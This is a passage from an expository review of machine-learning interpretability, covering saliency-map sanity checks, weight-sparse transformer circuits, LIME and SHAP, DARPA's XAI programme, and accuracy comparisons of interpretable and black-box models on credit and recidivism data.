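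*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result of the first test depends on the images used. If a photograph contains a single object, a good explanation of a trained network and a meaningless one of a random network may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps also differed visibly from those of a random network, so on this evidence the checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

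The reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't restore trust in its pictures of ordinary photographs, because a user still couldn't tell a trained network's picture from a random network's. Passing the checks is also weak evidence for a method, since a program that drew random blotches using the network's weights as the random seed would pass the first test. Adebayo and colleagues presented the checks as a minimum to meet before using a method, and the 2021 paper points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

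Researchers have adopted the checks on those terms. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists both as ways to evaluate such methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first to an image network designed to show which patches it uses, and found that its maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

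Researchers now face the same choice with language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Most are transformers, a type of neural network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model, as Zhou and colleagues had done with image networks, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections for researchers to trace.

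After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It gradually raised the share of zeros, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero. Unlike the networks in *Optimal Brain Damage*, these models had to learn with few connections.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections (a circuit) that could do the task nearly as well when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

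One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, selects a single or a double quotation mark to close quoted text. One unit in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end. The sign of that value determines the closing mark. Deleting the few units in such circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

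Gao and colleagues' explanation of another circuit correctly predicted a mistake. The model's task was to close a list with either one bracket or two, and the circuit estimated the depth of nesting from the average number of opening brackets in the text so far. A very long list should lower that average, and the full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on them, which suggests that they used a similar method.

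A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Much of the difference arises because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at picking out scattered ones. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

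### Are the circuits real?

In 2026 Jacob Drori ran a test similar to the sanity checks on these circuits, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's at a point where the sentence called for "he" or "she". The search found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task. Circuits found this way for tasks the model did learn may therefore also include parts that don't reflect how the model does the task.

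Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person's. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have worked differently.

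Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also set unused units to zero, where Gao and colleagues had frozen them at their averages, and this made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. With averages, a circuit might have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage on new text, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. Reliable rules existed for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with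 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse training seems to make the weights more readable, but most of the weights that remain still have no reliable short description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

Larger sparse models exist, but they are far less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to suggest steps in mathematical proofs and set at most 90% of the weights to zero. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still reports that readability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

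### Explaining the dense model instead

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to address the inefficiency of sparse models: training them with less computation, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark in place of a double one. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

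Other work analyses the dense model directly, as Grad-CAM does with image networks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of language models. It found that these neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to break that activity into simpler features.

Such methods can be wrong in the same way as surrogate trees. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested another popular tracing tool on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of separate one-step calculations, which gave the right outputs but misdescribed how the network reached them.

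## LIME, SHAP and the DARPA programme: explanation after training becomes the norm

Grad-CAM explains an image network without changing it, but it doesn't work on other kinds of model, such as a bank's random forest. Trepan, a forerunner from 1995, works on any classifier, but it describes the whole model with one tree, and a tree small enough to read often makes different predictions from the model. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) made the task easier by explaining one prediction at a time. Both work on almost any model and don't change its predictions, so a team could follow Breiman's advice to put accuracy first and add explanations afterwards.

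### LIME fits a small model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is local because each explanation applies only near one case, and model-agnostic because it needs nothing from the model except predictions. Explaining a prediction takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a product review or greying out random patches of a photograph.
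2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the predictions, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

The weight is *π* = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. With *σ* at 1, a copy at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02. The linear model *g* is the one that minimises

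Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f* is the black box and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The user also sets a limit on the number of words or patches in the explanation, often ten, because nobody can read a linear model with thousands of weights. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. An image network took about ten minutes.

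The model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, which multiplies its two inputs, shows what "local" means. Suppose LIME explains the prediction at (1, 1) using nearby points (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*), where *a* and *b* are small. The output is 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*, and *ab* is tiny (0.01 if both changes are 0.1), so the slope is +1 for both inputs. Near (1, −1), the output is −1 − *a* + *b* + *ab*, so the slope for *x*₁ is −1. Each explanation is correct near the point where LIME made it, but someone who had seen only the first would expect a higher *x*₁ to raise the output in the second case too, when it would lower it. Further away, the linear fit from (1, 1), *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, also predicts the wrong value. It gives −3 at (−1, −1), where the model's output is 1.

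Ribeiro and colleagues knew that one local explanation reveals little about the whole model. Their companion method, SP-LIME, picks a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important inputs. It would not reliably help here, because it considers the size of each weight but not its sign. After choosing the case at (1, 1), it would gain nothing by adding the one at (1, −1).

The researchers tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by training logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words. This is a good result, but it comes from models simple enough to check, and the models that most need explaining are more complex.

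### Huskies, wolves and snow

For one of their experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in a snowy scene and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

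The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered again.

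Ten of the 27 participants trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. Three independent judges read the answers and found that the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Highlighted patches are also well suited to showing this kind of flaw. LIME would not have exposed a classifier that relied on the overall tint of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a model that labels sepia pictures "retro".

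Another of their examples shows why test-set accuracy could not have replaced the explanations. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. After the researchers removed many such words, a retrained version scored only 88.6% on the held-out messages. But on web pages about the same subjects, the first version scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The held-out messages had the same peculiarity as the training data, as in the case of the hospital records that made asthma look protective. Online workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the better classifier after comparing explanations of the two.

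### SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form:

prediction = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₘ

Here *φ*₀ is a baseline, the prediction for a case about which nothing is known, and every other *φ* is the contribution of one input. The methods differ in how they divide up the total. To find the right division, Lundberg and Lee used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. They called the result SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

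The calculation starts at the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. The change from switching an input can depend on which inputs have already been switched, so it is averaged over every possible order. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), there are two orders.

| Order | Change from setting *x*₁ to 1 | Change from setting *x*₂ to 1 |
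|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₂ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output of 1 is therefore split equally. In general, with *m* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*f*(*S* and *j*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

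Lundberg and Lee's main argument for this rule is a uniqueness theorem. They required that the contributions add up exactly to the prediction, that a missing input gets zero, and that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. Only the Shapley value meets all three. LIME with its usual weights, which favour only copies close to the original, does not. A different set of weights, which favours copies that keep nearly all of the case's inputs or almost none, makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values.

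An exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. SHAP programs therefore sample the subsets, except for some types of model that allow a shortcut. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from other cases. It usually draws these values as if the inputs were unrelated, which can create impossible patients, a problem Trepan also had.

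### What equal shares can hide

The theorem shows that the division is consistent, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A model that averages its inputs, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, also has an output of 1 at (1, 1), and SHAP again gives each input 0.5. Returning *x*₁ to zero would halve the average but reduce the product to zero. A rejected loan applicant deciding what to change would need to know which of the two models the bank used, and couldn't tell from the SHAP values because they are identical.

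SHAP and LIME can also appear to contradict each other when both are right. At (1, −1), where the product is −1, SHAP assigns −0.5 to each input and LIME gives slopes of −1 for *x*₁ and +1 for *x*₂. LIME describes how the output would respond to a small change in the case, while SHAP accounts for the difference between the case and the baseline. SHAP's values therefore depend on the baseline. If it were (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), *x*₂ would get all the credit at (1, 1), because *x*₁ would be the same in the baseline and the case.

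*Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), an account of a workshop talk, turns this into a general objection. SHAP provably gives the right answer for an additive model, but people can read such a model without it. In a network with very many interacting inputs, each SHAP value averages over so many combinations that it may no longer mean anything useful. The title goes somewhat too far, because a rough explanation can still catch a gross error. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number helped to predict the diagnosis. An explanation that ranked patient ID as the most influential input would show that something was wrong, however complicated the model.

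### DARPA's programme and its chart

The US Department of Defense wanted analysts and drone operators to be able to judge when to rely on AI. In 2016 DARPA, its research agency, called for proposals for models that people could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The resulting Explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* gives its dates as 2017–2021. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

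*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions that a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" MYCIN's WHY command had addressed the first question in the 1970s by printing a rule, but the models that DARPA had in mind contained no rules.

The programme's best-known product may be a chart of learning performance against explainability. On it, deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, decision trees are at the opposite extreme, and methods such as random forests lie between them. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two qualities. They called the chart "notional": its axes have no units, and the positions don't come from measurements.

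Such a chart could not have accurately shown measured results anyway, because it gives each method a single position for all problems. In Breiman's ten comparisons, a forest was much more accurate than a single tree on some data sets and barely more accurate on others. The chart fairly summarises what many researchers believed in 2016, and it was roughly right for photographs but a guess for tables of patient records.

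DARPA backed three strategies for making models both accurate and explainable. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to generate explanations in words. "Interpretable models" meant improving models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate model that people could understand, and Gunning and Aha's example was work by Ribeiro and colleagues. The programme therefore did not assume that explanations had to come after training. But only model induction could be applied to a finished model of any type, and an organisation that already had an accurate model had little reason to start again.

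### What DARPA learned from 12,700 participants

In July 2021 the programme's manager, Matt Turek, summarised its results in a briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that the teams' studies had involved 12,700 people, about 10,800 of whom had taken part unsupervised, for instance through online platforms.

The participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that only gave decisions. Explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. The briefing gives no effect sizes, and the evaluation report it cites for these findings dates from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

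People's preference for explanations is poor evidence that explanations help them. A study of radiologists was more informative. The radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung, and they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm, including its mistakes.

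One project, Guided Zoom, used explanation to raise accuracy. It checks which part of a photograph an image classifier relied on, compares it with the evidence the classifier used in training, and can correct the prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. As with Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of AlexNet, the improved classifier was no easier to understand than the old one. Turek still showed the 2016 chart in this briefing, with the same "notional" label.

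### How quickly the field grew

LIME appeared just after the surge of interest that Molnar and colleagues dated to around 2015. In 2019, Gunning and Aha listed workshops on explainable AI at several of the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. In 2025, a search by Suh and colleagues found more than 18,000 papers on the subject.

SHAP became especially common in medicine. Charles Darwin University's *First hype cycle AI development put tech above humans* describes a review of research on biomedical sensing and imaging from 2017 to 2023, which found SHAP was the most popular explanation method. The reviewers called those years the "first hype cycle" of explainable AI and complained that researchers had put the technology ahead of the people meant to use it. Tests with people were rare, which gives that complaint some support.

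### Lipton's doubts about the word "interpretability"

As the field grew, Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that researchers had not agreed on what they were trying to achieve. He observed that many papers declared their models interpretable without saying why, and that the rest gave differing reasons. Some researchers wanted users to trust the model, some hoped to discover causes, and others wanted to check that decisions were fair. An explanation that serves one of these aims may be useless for another.

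Lipton also separated several meanings of a "transparent" model. A person might be able to hold the model in mind and work through it by hand in reasonable time. Each input and weight might have a meaning of its own, or the training procedure might be understood well enough to know that it will settle on a single solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test but passes the last. A deep decision tree can be harder to work through than a small neural network. So whether linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, as is commonly claimed, depends on which meaning is used.

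Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups are presumably more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu badly, so a model that leaves out these factors can make vaccination appear harmful.

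Lipton warned that people might optimise post-hoc explanations to be convincing. If a program learns to explain its moves in a game by imitating human players' explanations, what it produces will sound plausible whether or not it describes how the program chose the moves. Universities have also given plausible but false explanations, attributing admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was an applicant's race or gender.

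In the same article, Lipton argued for post-hoc explanation. We find doctors' explanations of their decisions useful, even though we can't inspect their brains and the explanations may come from a different process from the one that made the decisions. A diagnostic model that points to similar past patients can help a doctor without revealing how it works. Post-hoc methods also don't reduce accuracy. Lipton worried that insisting on transparency could, and that choosing a simpler model to win doctors' trust might mean worse care for patients.

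The comparison with people supports both sides. We accept people's explanations without seeing the mechanism behind them, but the admissions example shows that such explanations can mislead us. Lipton concluded that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it, which researchers can test.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Results are mixed on whether explanations help people make better decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study with the company Feedzai in which fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases whose outcomes were already known. Some analysts saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, a method for tree-based models. None of the three explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

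*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found the opposite in manufacturing. People who worked with an explainable AI had a median error rate one fifth as high as people who worked with a black box.

These results don't conflict if DARPA was right that the benefit depends on the task. They may also differ because some explanations are easier for users to check. The students in the husky experiment could see that the highlighted patches were snow, and they knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A fraud analyst who learns that the size of a purchase added 0.2 to its score has no similar way to tell whether that increase was justified.

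### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Another way to apply Lipton's test is to ask how much of a model an explanation conveys. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer measured this without involving people. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation.

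They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real data sets, then explained each with four methods. Two of these, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE), draw a curve for each input. ALE adds up small changes in the prediction between neighbouring values of an input, using only cases with values in that range. This avoids most of the unrealistic combinations of inputs that partial dependence can create.

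SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer first turned the explanations into curves. For SHAP, they grouped cases with similar values of an input and averaged the contributions in each group. For LIME, they multiplied each slope by the input's distance from its average, then grouped and averaged the results in the same way. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added these values and a constant. They fitted nothing else, so that a good score would reflect the explanation rather than the way the curves were combined.

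The first column of figures below shows how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes on the data sets with yes/no answers. The second shows how much of the variation in the black box's predictions the rebuilt version reproduced, across all 13 data sets.

| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes | Share of the black box's variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
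| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 71% |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

LIME scores low partly because its regression shrinks its slopes towards zero, so its curves tend to have the right shape but too little height. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves, LIME's share rose from 54% to 76%, while SHAP's rose only from 80% to 82%. SHAP beat partial dependence overall, but did very slightly worse on artificial data with unrelated inputs. The researchers had proved that partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive summary of a model in this situation. They also left out one real data set on which partial dependence had failed badly for one of the black boxes, which raised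 the method's average.

Each rebuilt predictor was a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so none could represent interactions between inputs. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with each input equally often −1 and +1, SHAP gives *x*₁ a contribution of 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and −0.5 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is −1. These average to zero, so SHAP's curve for *x*₁ is flat, like the partial dependence plot. Each SHAP explanation adds up exactly to its own prediction, but a reader who tried to generalise from many of them to a new case would learn nothing about this model.

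Selbæk and Hammer also used their data to check other ways of scoring explanations. They shuffled the values along each curve, which makes the explanation worthless, and counted how often the original scored better than the shuffled version on each measure. The original scored better 99.5% of the time on their own measure, but only 35% of the time on a common measure called infidelity, and less than 30% of the time on two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs. A high score for brevity is evidently no sign that an explanation is correct, even though short explanations are easier to read.

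### Is 0.017 a high price?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Cynthia Rudin's view that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and the SHAP curves predicted the outcomes almost as well as the additive model did. They argue that explaining the black box keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown.

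The accuracy figures support the first half of that argument. An AUC of 0.917 means that the black box misorders 83 in 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. The additive model misorders 100, or 17 more.

The SHAP curves predict the outcome well, with an AUC of 0.895, but that doesn't show that they describe the black box well. They missed a fifth of the variation in its predictions. Craven's exchange-rate tree had a similar problem. The additive model's curves are the model itself, so they describe it completely. Choosing the black box over the additive model therefore raises the AUC from 0.900 to 0.917 but leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

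In practice, the gap could be larger, because the black-box figure is an average over four kinds of model and a team would normally use whichever did best on its own data. It could also be smaller, because the additive model used splines and had no terms for pairs of inputs. Selbæk and Hammer did not test a model like GA2M, which had been more accurate than splines on the pneumonia records.

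## Later tests of the trade-off on credit, crime and medical records

Selbæk and Hammer's black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. A gap like this can arise because a readable model can't express the patterns in the data, or because somebody chose a weak readable model or trained it badly. In the second case, a better readable model would close the gap. The early comparisons rarely separated the two causes. Later researchers tried to, often with loan, court and patient records, and some also asked whether a small gain on a test set is useful outside it.

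### Diminishing returns

The British statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that much of the apparent progress since the first simple classifiers was an illusion. He argued that simple models capture most of what anyone can predict, and that the gains from complex models are often so small that they disappear in practice.

He illustrated this with a regression in which every input has a correlation of *τ* with the outcome and *ρ* with every other input. After the model has used *d* inputs, the share of the outcome's variance that it leaves unexplained simplifies to

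*V*(*d*) = 1 − *dτ*²/(1 + (*d* − 1)*ρ*).

If both correlations are 0.5, the first input explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third adds 4.2. The total never passes 50%, however many inputs are added. Each input would be as informative as the first if used alone, but most of its information is already in the earlier ones. Hand expected extra complexity to bring similarly diminishing returns.

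To check this on real problems, he picked ten data sets at random. For each, he compared the lowest published error he could find with the error of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that classifies cases by a weighted sum of their inputs. The last column below shows how much the linear method improved on always guessing the most common class, as a share of the improvement made by the best published method.

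| Data set | Lowest published error | Linear method | Always guessing | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19.8% | 22.1% | 35.0% | 85% |
| Breast cancer | 2.6% | 3.8% | 34.5% | 96% |
| Congressional votes | 2.7% | 4.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| Faulty digit display | 26.5% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Satellite images | 8.5% | 16.0% | 75.8% | 89% |
| Image segmentation | 1.4% | 8.3% | 76.0% | 91% |

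On the heart disease data, the linear method matched the best published error of 14.1%. Its error on the diabetes data was 22.1%, lower than the 24.2% Breiman had reported for a random forest, though the two figures come from different tests.

Jerome Friedman, who had introduced partial dependence plots, interpreted the same numbers differently. In *Comment* (Friedman, 2006), he pointed out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the ten data sets, and nearly six times as many on image segmentation. He wrote that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. He conceded that picking the best result from the literature makes the complex methods look better than they are by an unknown amount.

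Friedman also thought error rates were a crude measure. To classify a patient correctly, a model only has to pick the more likely outcome. A model that estimates the probabilities much better may therefore have a similar error rate but rank patients by risk far more accurately.

Hand's percentages measure how much a simple model can learn, while Friedman's ratios are closer to measuring the extra errors a user would accept by choosing one. On the breast cancer data, the linear method would make 12 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the best method. Those mistakes are a small part of what there was to predict, but a hospital would want to avoid them.

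### Borrowers who changed

Hand also argued that future cases rarely resemble the test set. He had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and a linear classifier on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on the other half of those 5,000 and on later customers, up to the 60,000th.

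The tree was better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn whether a loan would be repaid, and by the time it had outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it was already considering roughly the 40,000th. The tree's advantage would therefore have been fading just as the bank could start using it.

Other mismatches have the same effect. A diagnostic model built on one hospital's patients reflects who gets referred to that hospital. A bank may define a default as falling three months behind on payments, then decide later that four months would be more useful. Hand argued that the broad patterns a simple model captures are more likely to hold after such changes than the details a complex one adds.

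Friedman agreed that these problems were important and neglected, but he did not agree that older methods are better protected from them. Most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and an analyst who expects change can use it to loosen the fit. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that the advances had been substantial and that error ratios might suit the zip code example, where he imagined that little changes over time. He still doubted that the advances were as large in practice as people claimed. The loan data support him, but they come from one bank and cover only one tree and one linear model.

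### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO held a public competition for explainable models. FICO, formerly called Fair, Isaac, is the credit-scoring company where Bruce Hoadley had built his Fat Scorecard. It supplied about 10,000 applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 inputs from credit records. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and explain their predictions. About half of the borrowers did fall behind.

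A team led from Duke University entered an interpretable model, rather than the black box with added explanations that most people would have expected. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) reasoned that each input was already meaningful by itself, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

Their model first sorts the inputs into ten groups of one to four, such as three measures of how long someone has had credit. Each group is a small additive model with its own estimate of the risk:

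*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ))

Here σ converts a number into a probability, *b*ₖ is a constant, and each *f*ⱼ turns one input into points. A second step combines the ten estimates into a final probability:

*r* = σ(*b* + Σ *α*ₖ*r*ₖ)

One input is an outside estimate of creditworthiness. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points, and 64 to 70 adds 1.017. The points keep falling as the value rises, and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. For an applicant with an estimate of 33, this group alone gives a risk of 81.9%. Chen and colleagues forced the points to move in one direction, and the weights *α*ₖ to be zero or positive, so a better record can never raise the predicted risk. Lending rules make this guarantee important, and an ordinary neural network doesn't provide it.

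Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared their model with its rivals by tenfold cross-validation. They trained each rival twice, once on the original inputs and once on the yes/no inputs that their model uses, such as "estimate below 64".

| Model | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, yes/no inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model | – | 73.8% |
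| Duke model without the ten groups | – | 73.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Single CART tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The Duke model also had the highest AUC, 0.806 against 0.800 for XGBoost on the yes/no inputs. Neither lead is statistically significant, so the result is best treated as a tie. With the original inputs, XGBoost beat logistic regression by one percentage point. Preparing the inputs better raised logistic regression by 3.2 points, so the preparation mattered more than the choice between a readable model and a black box.

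The random forest's results are suspicious because it did worse than a single tree in both columns, whereas forests did better on all ten data sets in Breiman's comparison. The team may not have tuned it well. Efron's rule that new methods look better than old ones also applies to new readable methods.

IBM's winning entry was even simpler, with two rules of three conditions each, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the company's account of its explanation software. The rules were 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Two short rules suited the evaluation well, because FICO's evaluators had shown data scientists the entrants' explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what each model would predict.

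Chen and colleagues built a credit model that anyone could read, but they doubted that a lender would want it. The competition had asked only for explanations, and a company may prefer to keep its formula secret. Some banks may therefore use black boxes for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

### A rule list for predicting arrests

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box mainly because its maker doesn't publish the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores and records of later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, which let researchers test other models on the same people.

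Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, used the records to test CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules. One of its lists predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
- has more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and as random forests and support vector machines trained on the same records.

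*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reached a similar result with other models. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of the defendants. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%, and a support vector machine with seven inputs for 65.2%. Always predicting no arrest would have been correct for about 55%.

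These results are strong evidence that the courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy. They are weaker evidence that no black box could do better, because the researchers' models used only the few columns ProPublica had published. COMPAS can draw on a questionnaire with more than 100 items, and a black box trained on all the answers might predict more accurately. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, so every model here partly predicts whom the police will arrest.

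### Greedy trees and optimal trees

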